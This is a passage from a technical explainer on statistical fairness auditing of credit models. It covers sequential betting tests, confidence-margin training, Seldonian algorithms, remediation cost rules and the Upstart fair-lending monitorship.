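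A lender can also exploit repeated testing by adding data until the model passes. If the true gap is just above 0.05, the compliance test wrongly passes the model about 5% of the time at a single date, but about 18% of the time if the lender may stop at any of 12 monthly dates. The error rate rises because the lender lets the result decide when to stop while using a margin meant for a single test, not because adding data is itself a mistake.

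*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors that are correct with high probability at each step from those that are correct with high probability at all steps together. An ordinary confidence bound gives only the first guarantee, but a lender that may act on any month's result needs the second.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, construct such a test as a game. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the model breaks the policy. In each round, the lender looks at one reference applicant and one protected applicant, and multiplies the gambler's money by

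1 + λ × (R − P − ε)

R is 1 if the model approved the reference applicant and 0 if not, and P is the same for the protected applicant. λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the two decisions. With λ = 0.04 and ε = 0.05, the possible results are:

| Decisions | Money multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Reference applicant approved, protected applicant refused | 1.038 |
| Both approved or both refused | 0.998 |
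| Reference applicant refused, protected applicant approved | 0.958 |

The average multiplier is 1 if the true gap is exactly 0.05 and below 1 if the gap is smaller, so the gambler can't make money on average when the model is compliant. The gambler starts with one dollar and can't go below zero, so by Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars against a compliant model is at most 5%. The lender declares a violation if the gambler reaches 20 dollars. The lender can check after every applicant and stop at any time, because the 5% limit covers all the checks together.

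The bet must never be negative. Chugg and colleagues give a range for λ that includes negative values, but with a negative λ the gambler would profit from a gap safely below the limit, and the test would flag compliant models. Reversing the bet on purpose, with λ again positive, gives a compliance test that the lender can repeat as often as it wants:

1 + λ × (ε − (R − P))

To look for gaps in both directions, Chugg and colleagues run two games at once and require either one to reach 40 dollars. By the same reasoning as the Bonferroni correction, testing 20 groups would require 400 dollars.

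If the lender's true gap is 0.07, a gambler who knew the best bet would need about 14,800 applicants on average to reach 20 dollars. The ordinary violation test needs 15,300 for 80% power at a single date. Both figures assume that half the applicants come from each group. In practice, the gambler has to learn the best bet from earlier rounds, which takes longer. Betting has the greatest advantage when violations are severe, because the game can end early.

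Chugg and colleagues tried the betting method on credit, census and insurance data, testing against a gap of zero. They compared it with a conventional test repeated on successive batches. Without a correction, the conventional test was sometimes faster, but only with a false positive rate above 50%. With a correction that halves the permitted error rate for each new batch, it was usually slower than the betting method.

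If the data run out before the gambler has enough money, one final random draw can still lead to a finding of violation. A gambler with eight dollars would have a 40% chance of that finding. The draw keeps the guarantee and adds power, but a regulator might find it hard to defend a verdict that depended on it.

If the number of checks is known, a simple correction such as Bonferroni may be enough. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitored whether mortgage models' scores still predicted early repayment. In simulations with 36 monthly checks, intervals valid at every date were about as wide as Bonferroni intervals. By the 240th check, the intervals valid at every date were about a quarter narrower than those from rules that spread the 5% error rate over an unlimited number of checks.

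Some monitoring methods use an alarm level tuned on past data instead. Roy and colleagues tested a method that adds up increases in the disparity over time. Its false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the simulated cohort than on the disease, so a level tuned on one cohort did not transfer to another.

Disparities close to the limit remain hard to judge with sequential tests. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested income-prediction models against a tolerance of 0.05, one record at a time. They declared a violation when the best explanation above the tolerance fitted the data 16 times as well as the best one within it. On the Adult data, audits of two models with selection-rate gaps of about 0.17 needed around 200 records. The same models had true positive rate gaps of 0.075 and 0.082, and 80% and 70% of the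 audits of those gaps, respectively, ended without a verdict, although up to 3,362 records were available. The stopping rule has no exact error guarantee, and it wrongly flagged one compliant model in 2 of 20 runs.

### Choosing among measures, and deciding in advance

Pitsiorlas and colleagues also show that the result often depends on the measure. Six of their eight models passed the 0.05 limit on one measure and failed it on the other. One model, trained to equalise selection rates, had a gap of 0.004 in selection rates and 0.32 in true positive rates. A company could report that this model passed and a critic could report that it failed, each by choosing a different measure.

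A statistical correction can account for sampling error when several measures are tried, but it can't determine which measure to use. As with groups, the risk of wrongful approval stays at 5% if the model must pass on every measure. If passing on any one of four independent measures is enough, the risk could reach 19% when the true values are all just over their limits. A developer who tests several candidate models and keeps whichever passes takes the same kind of risk.

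No correction works if the auditor hides some of the tests. In the table of six groups, Benjamini-Hochberg did not flag group E because its p-value of 0.045 was above its cut-off of 0.0417. If the lender left out group F, leaving five tests, E's cut-off would rise to 0.05 and the procedure would flag E. A reader who saw only those five results could not tell that one was missing.

Advance registration makes such omissions visible. Before looking at the outcomes, the auditor deposits a dated plan that outsiders can later compare with the published results. For the lender, the plan would specify the measures and their limits, the groups and their comparison groups, the test dates, the correction, and whether the model has to pass every test. The lender could still explore the data afterwards, but it would label those results as exploratory and confirm them on new applicants.

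Xu registered the time windows, tolerance and hypotheses before downloading the loan records. The main alarm in the published paper differs from the registered one, but Xu discloses the change and reports the registered version separately. Because the original plan was registered, readers can see that the alarm changed and compare the two results.

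## Can a model be trained to meet the constraint with a stated confidence?

A lender whose model may break the policy can train a new one with the fairness limit built in. In large samples, training can meet the limit with a stated confidence if it keeps the measured gap below the limit by a margin. If training only keeps the measured gap within the limit, and doing so reduces accuracy, about half of the resulting models exceed the limit in the population, however much data the lender has.

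### Why half of the trained models exceed the limit

Training searches for the parameters, the numbers inside a model, that make its predictions as accurate as possible. Suppose the lender requires a measured gap of at most 0.05 on its 2,000 training applicants. If a larger gap would allow more accurate predictions, the search ends with a measured gap at the 0.05 limit, which makes the constraint binding.

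The measured gap is the true gap plus the sampling error, so for this model

true gap = 0.05 − sampling error

About half the time, the sampling error is negative, so the true gap is above 0.05. With the lender's standard error of 0.024, about one trained model in six would have a true gap above 0.074. More data reduces the size of the violations but not their frequency. Among models that exceed the limit, the average excess is about 0.019 with 2,000 applicants and 0.005 with 32,000.

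Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove a general result in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*. If training requires the estimate plus z standard errors to be at most ε, the true disparity of the trained model approximately follows a normal distribution with mean ε − z × SE and standard deviation SE. The plain constraint has z = 0, so the distribution is centred on ε and the true disparity exceeds ε about half the time.

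The theorem requires a binding constraint, smooth functions, a single best model and a fixed number of parameters. Under these conditions, any large training set leads to nearly the same model, so the search can do little to exploit chance features of one sample. Neural networks usually have many equally good parameter settings, so the theorem usually doesn't apply to them. A flexible model that overfits a small sample could exceed the limit more than half the time.

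### Adding the margin during training

The correction is to use the compliance test as the training constraint, which limits the search to models that would pass it. The next table applies this to the lender, with a standard error of 0.024 throughout.

| Chance that the true gap is within 0.05 | z-multiple | Largest measured gap allowed in training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.050 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.044 |
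| 75% | 0.67 | 0.034 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.019 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 0.010 |

This constraint is hard to use directly because the standard error changes with the model's parameters. Even if the plain constraint has a convenient mathematical shape, the version with a margin generally doesn't, and standard training algorithms can then settle on a poor solution. Xue and colleagues therefore replace the margin with a worst case. They consider every way of reweighting the n training records that stays close to equal weights, and require the disparity to be within the limit under the least favourable weights. If p₁ to pₙ are the weights, they must satisfy

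Σ (n × pᵢ − 1)² ≤ z²

In large samples, the worst-case disparity is the estimate plus z standard errors, so nobody has to calculate the standard error separately. The training algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit the model with a penalty on the worst-case disparity.
2. Raise the penalty if that disparity is above the limit, and lower it if it is below.
3. Repeat until the penalty settles.

The first step fits the model using a smooth curve in place of the yes-or-no decisions, because those decisions have no slope that the fitting can use. The second step uses the actual decisions.

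Xue and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data, limiting the difference in selection rates between men and women to values from 0.01 to 0.05. They treated the whole dataset as the population so that they would know the true disparity, and drew 100 training samples from it for each setting. The plain constraint kept the true disparity within the limit about half the time. When they set the margin for 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% confidence, the share of runs within the limit matched the target.

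Requiring 95% confidence that the constraint was met raised the classification error rate by about 2% compared with the plain constraint. The margin alone caused this increase, because the plain constraint already included the limit. On a dataset of credit card clients, grouped by whether they had a graduate degree, the error rate rose only slightly. The error added by the margin should shrink as data accumulate, while the error added by the limit itself remains.

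For a lender with approval rates near one half, the method would be stricter than its stated confidence requires. To apply the reweighting to a gap between two rates, Xue and colleagues treat each group's share of the data as fixed. Giving more weight to approved applicants in the reference group then raises the number of approvals but not the number of applicants it is divided by. This raises the lender's margin from 0.040 to about 0.054, and its chance of compliance from 95% to near 99%. The excess is smaller when few people receive the favourable prediction, as in the Adult data, and 100 repetitions might be too few to detect it.

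When training pushes a model up to several limits at once, the risk of exceeding at least one of them grows. A model trained against two independent limits at 95% confidence each meets both only about 90% of the time. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, this method therefore needs a larger multiple of the standard error for each limit, unlike the all-groups approval rule.

### Choosing a model on one part of the data and testing it on another

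A model trained with the margin passes the compliance test on its training data by construction, so the lender learns nothing by rerunning the test there. On 2,000 new applicants, the same model would pass only about half the time, because its true gap is typically near 0.010, the largest measured gap that passes. Doubling the margin in training would raise the chance of passing to about 88%.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built a training method around such a separate test. The journal *Science* published a later version in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The basic version works as follows:

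1. Split the data at random, with 20% for choosing a model and 80% for testing it.
2. On the first part, find the most accurate model that seems likely to pass the test. The prediction uses twice the usual margin.
3. On the second part, calculate an upper confidence bound on that model's disparity.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The second step can use any search method because the guarantee comes entirely from the test. A poor search only makes the algorithm more likely to return no solution. In that case, the user keeps the existing way of making decisions, which may itself be unfair.

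The stated confidence applies to all runs of the algorithm, including those that return no model. At 95% confidence, at most 5% of runs return a model that breaks the limit, but the share of returned models that comply can be lower than 95%. If every candidate had a true disparity just above the limit, about 5% of runs would return a model, and all of those models would break the limit.

In their main fairness experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. The disparity was the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women, and it was limited to 0.05 with 95% confidence. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a difference of 0.27 or 0.28. The Seldonian algorithm reduced the difference to 0.03, and a variant that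 also penalised the disparity during the search reduced it to 0.00. The squared prediction error rose slightly. The standard methods had neither the limit nor the margin, so this increase reflects both.

The algorithm returned a model in all 43,303 trials, but each trial left out only one student, so the training data were almost identical across trials. A simulation with 2,000 independent datasets is better evidence for the guarantee. In that simulation, the version based on Student's t-test, which is close to the normal formula, broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials. It needed about 1,500 records to return a model in more than half of trials. A version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size, never broke the limit but needed about 500,000 records.

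The lender has too little data for this method if its policy limits gaps in both directions. The test set would have 1,600 applicants. Allowing a 2.5% error rate in each direction gives a margin of at least 0.053, so even a model with a measured gap of zero would fail.

### What later work found

In the 2019 work, the researchers also predicted whether students' grades would exceed 3.0, using five definitions of fairness. Each of the other fairness-aware algorithms they tried was very unfair under at least one definition, according to their UMass Amherst page, *AI Safety*.

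*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a Seldonian algorithm becomes almost certain to return a model as the data grow. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) explains the doubled margin. The search checks many models against the same data, so it overestimates the chance that the model it chooses will pass the test, and the wider margin partly compensates for this.

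Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, extended the method to representations, which are recodings of the data that other developers use to train their own models. Luo and colleagues aim to keep the gap in selection rates within the limit for every such model. To find the worst case, they train an adversary, a model that tries to predict group membership from the representation, and then use separate data to calculate an upper bound on the adversary's gap.

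On three real datasets, each of six competing methods either broke the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately. The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which training can only approximate. If a developer's model separates the groups better than the adversary did, that model's gap could exceed the bound.

Seldonian algorithms can certify the models they produce but can't regulate a model that someone else has trained, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out. A lender that buys its model from a supplier can still run the test on its own applicants, but if the model fails, the test doesn't show how to change it. There is also no standard, widely accepted way to train deep neural networks under constraints, so *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, 2025) provides a benchmark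 for comparing methods.

### Randomness from training

Most modern models learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each record or small batch of records. The trained model depends on which records arrive and in what order, so its disparity is partly random. *Fairness Uncertainty Quantification* (Roy and Mohapatra, 2026) constructs confidence intervals that reflect this randomness.

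In an example from an earlier version, Roy and Mohapatra (2023) trained a model under a fairness constraint 200 times on artificial data, with the same starting point and test data but a new stream of training records each time. The average gap in selection rates was 0.025, but in 2.5% of runs it was above 0.042. This procedure would therefore meet a lender's limit of 0.04 on average but sometimes produce a model that exceeds it.

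Repeating the training hundreds of times is expensive, so Roy and Mohapatra estimate the variation during a single pass through the data:

1. Train many copies of the model alongside the original.
2. For each record, multiply each copy's adjustment by a different random weight, with mean 1 and variance 1.
3. Measure the disparity of every copy on held-out data. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

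They prove that in large samples the copies vary around the original in the same way that the original varies around the best model. The 2023 proofs cover linear classifiers, which base each decision on a weighted sum of the inputs, but not neural networks, which they leave to future work. In experiments with artificial data and the Adult and COMPAS datasets, the intervals captured the variation between repeated runs well.

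The interval describes how the measured disparity would vary if the lender trained the model again. It leaves out the sampling error in the held-out data, because the lender tests every copy on the same people. In the example with 200 runs, the training variation has a standard deviation of about 0.009. The lender's sampling error of 0.024 is larger, but with about 16,000 test applicants the two would be similar.

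A lender that has finished training and will use one particular model doesn't need to add the training variation to its compliance test, because the test on new applicants measures that model's disparity. The variation matters when the lender retrains, for example every month, because the new model may fail even if the old one passed.

*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes a nested bootstrap to estimate how often a training procedure produces a model that isn't fair enough. The outer level repeats the split between training and validation data, and the inner level resamples the training data within each split. The paper also warns that fairness penalties pull a model's coefficients towards zero, which can make ordinary bootstrap intervals for those coefficients too narrow.

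### Choosing the fairest of many models

Developers usually train several models with different settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set. If they keep the model with the smallest measured gap, they favour models whose sampling errors happened to be negative, so the chosen model looks fairer than it is.

Suppose the lender trains several models that all have a true gap of 0.07, and measures each gap with a standard error of 0.024. The table shows what the smallest measured gap would be, on average.

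| Models compared | Smallest measured gap, independent errors | Smallest measured gap, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.027 |

Models scored on the same applicants usually have correlated errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, the model that looks fairest would still appear well within the limit, although its true gap is 0.07.

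Thomas and colleagues describe a related risk when a training algorithm searches for any model whose bound is within the limit. If each bound fails with probability δ, the chance of choosing a model that violates the constraint can be as high as δ times the number of models searched, up to 100%. They use the Bonferroni correction when the models come from a short list fixed in advance. A search over continuous parameters has an unlimited number of models, so they split the data instead.

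Xue and colleagues can still use the ordinary multiple when searching over continuous parameters on a single dataset, because under their conditions a large sample always leads to nearly the same model. The search then behaves almost as if there were only one candidate. A developer who compares many dissimilar models and picks the one with the smallest gap doesn't have this protection.

### Keeping data for the final test

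A final test on applicants whose data was not used to train or choose the model corrects for selection. If the lender picked the model with the smallest estimated gap from 20 models with true gaps of 0.07, the new estimate would average 0.07, and the model would pass the compliance test less than 1% of the time.

The final test needs as many people as any other compliance test. If the lender reserves a fifth of its data for it, the lender needs 14,500 applicants in total to test a model with no true gap on 2,900, and 41,000 to test one with a true gap of 0.02 on 8,200. The lender can't use the reserved applicants to train the model, which may make it less accurate.

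Data held out to tune the fairness penalty cannot also serve as an independent test, because it influences the model. Xue and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that fits the model on one half of the data and adjusts the penalty on the other. On the Adult data, the earlier method met the limit only slightly more often than the plain constraint did, and its error rate varied more.

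Test data lose their independence in the same way if the lender uses a failed result to guide the next attempt. The lender should either test each new model on new applicants, or decide before the first test how many attempts to allow and divide the error rate among them. After a pass, it must not retrain the model on all the data to regain some accuracy, because the retrained model would be untested.

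## What should be done with a borderline result before the model is changed?

Sudjianto and Burakov say that a 98.9% probability of a violation, as in their gender example, would typically justify remediation, which means changing, constraining or withdrawing the model. When the probability is only 55%, they suggest that more data, a sensitivity analysis or work on the features may be needed first. They give no advice for probabilities in between, where many real results fall. The lender's probability is about 80%, and correcting the standard error in the gender example lowers its probability from 98.9% to about 88%.

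### Weighing the cost of acting against the cost of waiting

An analyst can fill this gap by applying the earlier cost rule for flags to remediation. Let P be the probability that the model breaks the policy, C the cost of remediating a model that complies, and L the cost of leaving a model that doesn't comply in use. Remediation has the lower expected cost when

P > C / (C + L)

C is usually larger than the cost of a false flag because remediation changes the model itself.

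If a missed violation costs three times as much as needless remediation, a lender should remediate when the probability of a violation is above 25%. This lender's probability is 80%, so it should remediate even though its result is borderline. If needless remediation costs C, the expected cost is 0.2C for remediating and 0.8 × 3C, or 2.4C, for doing nothing.

The next table covers other cost ratios. The third column is based on a flat prior, and the last on the earlier prior from similar models, whose true gaps centred on 0.02.

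| L divided by C | Cut-off for P | Measured gap above which to act | Lender, flat prior (80%) | Lender, prior from similar models (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 0.010 | remediate | remediate |
| 3 | 25% | 0.034 | remediate | remediate |
| 1 | 50% | 0.050 | remediate | leave |
| 1/3 | 75% | 0.066 | remediate | leave |
| 1/9 | 90% | 0.081 | leave | leave |

With a ratio of three, the lender would remediate even a model with a measured gap of 0.04, which is inside the limit, because the probability of a violation would still be 34%. But the lender would also remediate a compliant model with a true gap of 0.03 about 44% of the time.

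The rule uses the Bayesian probability of a violation, so one minus the p-value can replace it only if the prior is flat. The choice of prior can change the decision. If the similar models' gaps had centred on 0.01 instead of 0.02, the lender's probability would be about 15%, and at a ratio of three the lender should leave the model unchanged.

L is hard to estimate, partly because L falls on applicants and C falls on the lender, so the lender has a reason to understate L. Counting the excess refusals is a start. Suppose 2,000 applications arrive each quarter and the model will be used for two years. If the true gap is 0.07, the model refuses about 12 more protected applicants per quarter than the policy allows, or about 96 over the two years.

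### How long can the lender wait?

The cost rule covers only two actions, but the lender can also postpone the decision and learn more. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on designing experiments with fairness in mind, defines the value of information as how much it is expected to reduce the lowest expected cost. This value is never negative, but it doesn't include the cost of obtaining the information or the harm done while the lender waits.

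When L is three times C, the lender's lowest expected cost is 0.2C. Perfect knowledge of the true gap would reduce that to zero, so more data is worth at most 0.2C. If the harm builds up evenly over two years, each month of waiting has an expected cost of 2.4C / 24, or 0.1C. Waiting more than two months would therefore cost more than the data could save.

| Probability of violation | Longest worthwhile wait, L = 3C | Longest worthwhile wait, L = C |
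|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6.5 months | 20 months |
| 80% | 2 months | 6 months |
| 88% | 1.1 months | 3.3 months |
| 98.9% | 3 days | 8 days |

These are upper limits, because real data would leave some uncertainty. They support Sudjianto and Burakov's advice both at 98.9%, where almost any delay does more harm than it could prevent, and at 55%, where there is time to check again.

Fan and Wang tested a rule that also allows a decision to be postponed. Its possible outcomes are remediation, more data, monitoring or no action, depending on the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds a threshold, the width of the interval and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. In their simulations, the rule had a false-alarm rate of 4% and a missed-bias rate of 5%, far below the rates given earlier for acting on the measured gap alone. The average cost fell by only 19%, probably because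 postponed decisions also have a cost.

They also applied the rule to 38 audits of benchmark datasets. The measured gap alone would have led to remediation in 32 of them. The rule sent 8 of these to remediation, 20 to data collection and 4 to monitoring. The audits show how cautious the rule is, but they can't show how often it is right because nobody knows the true disparities in those datasets.

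### An order of steps

A lender with a borderline result can start with the cheapest steps:

1. Check the data and the standard error.
2. Vary the measure, the categories and the threshold to see whether the decision changes.
3. Estimate how much more data would settle the matter.
4. Collect that data under a rule fixed in advance.
5. Limit the harm while the question is open.
6. Search for a model with a smaller disparity.
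7. Test any new model on fresh data.

The lender can search for another model while data come in, and the search also improves its estimate of the cost, C. If the search finds a model that is almost as accurate, C is small and the cut-off falls.

### Checking the result

A few recording errors can change a borderline result. Suppose 30 of the 342 protected applicants recorded as refused had in fact withdrawn their applications. Removing them raises the protected group's approval rate to 258 out of 570, or 0.453, and narrows the gap to 0.047. The probability of a violation falls from 80% to 46%. The lender should check for withdrawn, duplicate and incomplete applications in both groups, since correcting only the records that make the model look bad would bias the result.

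Missing group labels are harder to fix. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines audits that compare several remedies and recommend one. The recommendation can vary even when no labels are missing, so a change that appears when some are missing may have another cause. The paper therefore recommends that auditors report a baseline for this ordinary variation, such as the results of rerunning the audit with different random seeds.

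An error in the standard error may matter less than it seems. If the lender's standard error were twice as large, the probability of a violation would fall from 80% to 66%. With a flat prior, a larger standard error can never reduce this probability below 50%, because the estimate is above the limit. Correcting the standard error would more easily change the verdict of a test at 95% confidence than a decision with a 25% cut-off.

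The same approach works for the threshold. If L is three times C, the lender would remediate under any threshold below about 0.086, so a dispute over whether the threshold should be 0.04 or 0.06 wouldn't affect the decision. If L and C were equal, the lender would remediate under any threshold below 0.07.

For Information Value (IV), the analyst should also vary the categories. Sudjianto and Burakov note that finer categories typically raise both a feature's predictive IV and its demographic IV. Suppose a feature's IV between the lender's groups is 0.055 with ten categories and 0.042 with five. Only the first exceeds a limit of 0.05. Subtracting the bias that comes from the number of categories, as described earlier, leaves about 0.034 and 0.033, so that bias caused the apparent violation. But merging categories never increases the measured IV, so a lender that chooses them after seeing the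 results can make a feature look better without changing any decision.

### Would more data settle it?

The lender can estimate in advance how likely a larger sample is to settle the question. The calculation behind the table starts from a flat prior and the present estimate, adds new applicants to the existing 2,000, and applies both tests with a multiple of 1.645.

| Total applicants | Violation | Pass | Still borderline |
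|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 32% | under 1% | 68% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| 18,100 | 62% | 7% | 31% |
| 32,000 | 67% | 10% | 23% |

Doubling the data would take three months, and the result would still be borderline about two-thirds of the time. Reaching 18,100 applicants would take another two years, and the lender would have retired the model by then. Waiting for new applications therefore makes little sense if L is three times C. Scoring older applications with the same model is faster, but it helps only if the earlier applicants resemble the current ones.

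An outside auditor may have to choose between asking for more records and asking for access to the model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating a fairness gap. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs.

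Before it collects more data, the lender should write down the final sample size or date, the multiple of the standard error it will use, and what it will do if the result is still borderline. Because the lender is testing twice, a Bonferroni correction raises the multiple from 1.645 to 1.96. The plan for a second borderline result matters most, because Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that sequential audits of gaps near the limit often run out of data.

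Meanwhile, the lender can reduce the harm without deciding whether the model breaks the policy. For example, staff could review every refusal close to the cut-off score, whichever group the applicant belongs to. If this prevented half of the harm, it would be worth waiting up to four months instead of two.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an American lending platform that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Its models consider applicants' education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, feared that using education data would disadvantage communities of colour. In December 2020 they and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

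Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second of four reports, sets two conditions for pursuing a disparity further. The disparity must be statistically significant, with a p-value of at most 0.05 or a difference of more than two standard deviations. It must also be practically significant, which means that the protected group's approval rate is less than 0.90 times the comparison group's or, for interest rates, that the average difference exceeds 0.30 standard deviations.

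A disparity that met both conditions triggered a search for a less discriminatory model, but it was not a finding that Upstart had broken the law. The disparity in approval rates for Black applicants met both conditions. Women were also approved at a lower rate than men, but the ratio of the two rates was above 0.90. The disparity for Black applicants appeared again in later data, according to Relman Colfax's third report (2022).

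The invented lender would also have to search for an alternative under these rules, because its ratio is 0.86 and its gap is 2.9 standard deviations. The statistical condition tests only whether the gap differs from zero, and the practical condition compares the estimated ratio with 0.90 without allowing for sampling error. The upper bound on the lender's ratio is 0.94, so the true ratio could be above 0.90. That uncertainty is acceptable if the result only starts a search.

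The monitor would recommend an alternative model only if it passed the usual validation checks, its risk predictions were not meaningfully less accurate overall or for another group, and it did not create or worsen significant disparities for other groups. Among the candidates, Model 2 raised the approval ratio for Black applicants, and its prediction error was 4.8 points higher than that of Upstart's model. Model 4 brought every tested group to a ratio of at least 0.90, but its error was 15.3 points higher.

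Relman Colfax set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy at 10 points, the standard error of the average prediction error of Upstart's own model. It considered an alternative model viable if the average error was no more than 10 points worse, which admitted Model 2 and excluded Model 4. The firm argued that Upstart already accepted this much uncertainty whenever it put a model into use. In a supporting experiment, a less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the development period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This experiment is weak evidence because the choice of variables for that model drew on later data.

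The report also estimates the financial effects of Model 2. About 3.7% more applicants would have accepted loans, which would have increased Upstart's fees, but the expected profit of the banks and investors that fund the loans would have fallen by about 3.6%. These estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicted exactly right. Upstart replaced that model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2.

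Upstart had adopted most of the recommendations by the end, including the 0.90 trigger, but Relman Colfax's final report (2024) describes an impasse over the accuracy standard. Upstart compared two models on the same sets of loans and tested whether the difference in their errors was distinguishable from zero. It argued that Relman Colfax's standard would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. Relman Colfax replied that a lender that insists on equal measured performance will rarely if ever adopt a less discriminatory model, and that even elaborate testing then risks becoming "window-dressing". It conceded that a court could side with Upstart.

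Upstart's paired comparison is the better way to detect a loss of accuracy, because some sets of loans are harder to predict than others and this affects both models alike. But it also tests against zero, so it can reject an alternative over a loss too small to matter. The monitor's standard rightly allows a tolerance, but the size of that tolerance depends on the amount of testing. Relman Colfax calculated that Upstart's more extensive testing would shrink the tolerance from 10 points to about 5, so Model 2 would only just qualify. Under this standard, a lender with more data would have fewer acceptable alternatives for no good reason.

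A paired comparison against a tolerance chosen beforehand would avoid both problems. The monitor reports that some lenders already set a maximum loss, such as 5% on an accuracy measure. This would not settle the disagreement over how much accuracy a lender should give up. Since the 2026 change to Regulation B, there is also disagreement about whether federal credit law requires such a search.

### Ranking models by disparity and uncertainty

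A search can produce several candidates with different disparities, measured on different amounts of data. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *(Un)certainty of (Un)fairness*, rank models or human decision-makers by both the disparity and how certain it is. Among fair decision-makers they prefer the more certain cases, and among unfair ones they prefer the less certain cases, since the disparity may be due to chance.

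Their score has two inputs, the measured disparity δ and an uncertainty s between 0 and 1. To get s, they start from a flat prior on each group's rate, calculate the variance of the rate given the data, divide it by the largest value it could have, and average the two groups. The score is the distance from the worst case, a certain disparity of 1, minus the distance from the ideal, a certain disparity of 0:

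score = √((1 − δ)² + s²) − √(δ² + s²)

The lender's score is 0.860. With the same approval rates but a tenth as many applicants, it would be 0.845. More uncertainty lowers the score when the disparity is below 0.5 and raises it when the disparity is above 0.5.

Duong and Conrad warn that a recruiter who knows the method could look less discriminatory by rejecting everyone from a very small group, because the disparity is uncertain with so few cases. They suggest merging small groups to prevent this, but merging can also hide a disparity. If the model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another of the same size, the merged group's approval rate is an unremarkable 50%.

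Their test on the COMPAS data shows that a ranking can rest on very little information. They compared four models by the largest gap between any two racial groups, and for every model that gap was between the six Asian and the four Native American defendants. Logistic regression came first because it predicted no rearrest for two of the four Native Americans, while the other models predicted rearrest for all four. The score can help a lender choose between candidate models, but it has no threshold, so the lender can't use it to decide whether a model needs remediation.

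### Retesting after a change

Lenders usually try to fix a model because its measured gap was large, and part of a large gap is often sampling error. The next measurement then tends to be smaller even if nobody changes the model, which is called regression to the mean. With the prior from similar models, the lender's measured gap of 0.07 suggests a true gap of about 0.04. If the lender tested the unchanged model on 2,000 new applicants, the measured gap would be below the limit about 63% of the time. A lender that had adjusted the model before the second test would probably credit the adjustment for the smaller gap.

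To avoid this mistake, the lender should score the same new applicants with both the old and the new model. Suppose that among 600 protected applicants, 32 refusals become approvals and 8 approvals become refusals, while among 1,400 reference applicants, 20 decisions change in each direction. The gap shrinks by 24/600, or 0.04. Only the changed decisions contribute to the sampling error, so the standard error of the reduction is 0.011, and the lower 95% bound is 0.021. If the lender had tested the models on separate samples, the standard error would have been 0.034, too large to establish that the gap had shrunk.

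It is easier to show that the change reduced the gap than to show that the new model meets the threshold. If the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.02 on these applicants, the upper bound on the new gap would still be about 0.06, so the new model would also be borderline. Relman Colfax tested whether each reduction in a disparity was statistically significant, but did not require the reduction to reach a minimum size.

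### Does waiting for evidence fail small groups?

A small group may never provide enough data for a conclusive result, so a rule that requires one can leave the group's members unprotected indefinitely. The Upstart monitor did not test disparities for Native American or multiracial applicants because it considered its estimates of who belonged to those groups unreliable. Fan and Wang's rule did worst when harmful disparities were very rare. It waited too long, which made its loss 54.5% higher than that of the best rule for those conditions. Fan and Wang accept that rare but serious violations may call for precautionary policies.

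Researchers have disagreed for years about what to do with a borderline result. Duong and Conrad describe an earlier proposal to ignore very small subgroups, because there are so many that someone could accuse any model of discriminating against one. Critics answered that small minorities are often the people most vulnerable to discrimination.

The cost rule protects small groups more than a test at 95% confidence does, because uncertainty moves the probability of violation towards 50%, well above a 25% cut-off. For a group of 60 applicants, the lender would act on almost any measured gap above zero. But it would also act almost half the time when the true gap was zero, so with 20 such groups it would constantly be changing its model.

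Fan and Wang suggest pooling data from other sources, using informative priors, or hierarchical modelling, which estimates many groups together and pulls the uncertain estimates towards the average. This reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a real disparity. Suppose the model approves 21 of the 60 applicants, a rate of 0.35 and a gap of 0.15. The probability of a violation is 94% with a flat prior but only 17% with the prior from similar models, because data on 60 people do little to shift the belief that gaps are usually near 0.02. If the group is in an unusual position, that belief may be wrong for the people who most need protection.

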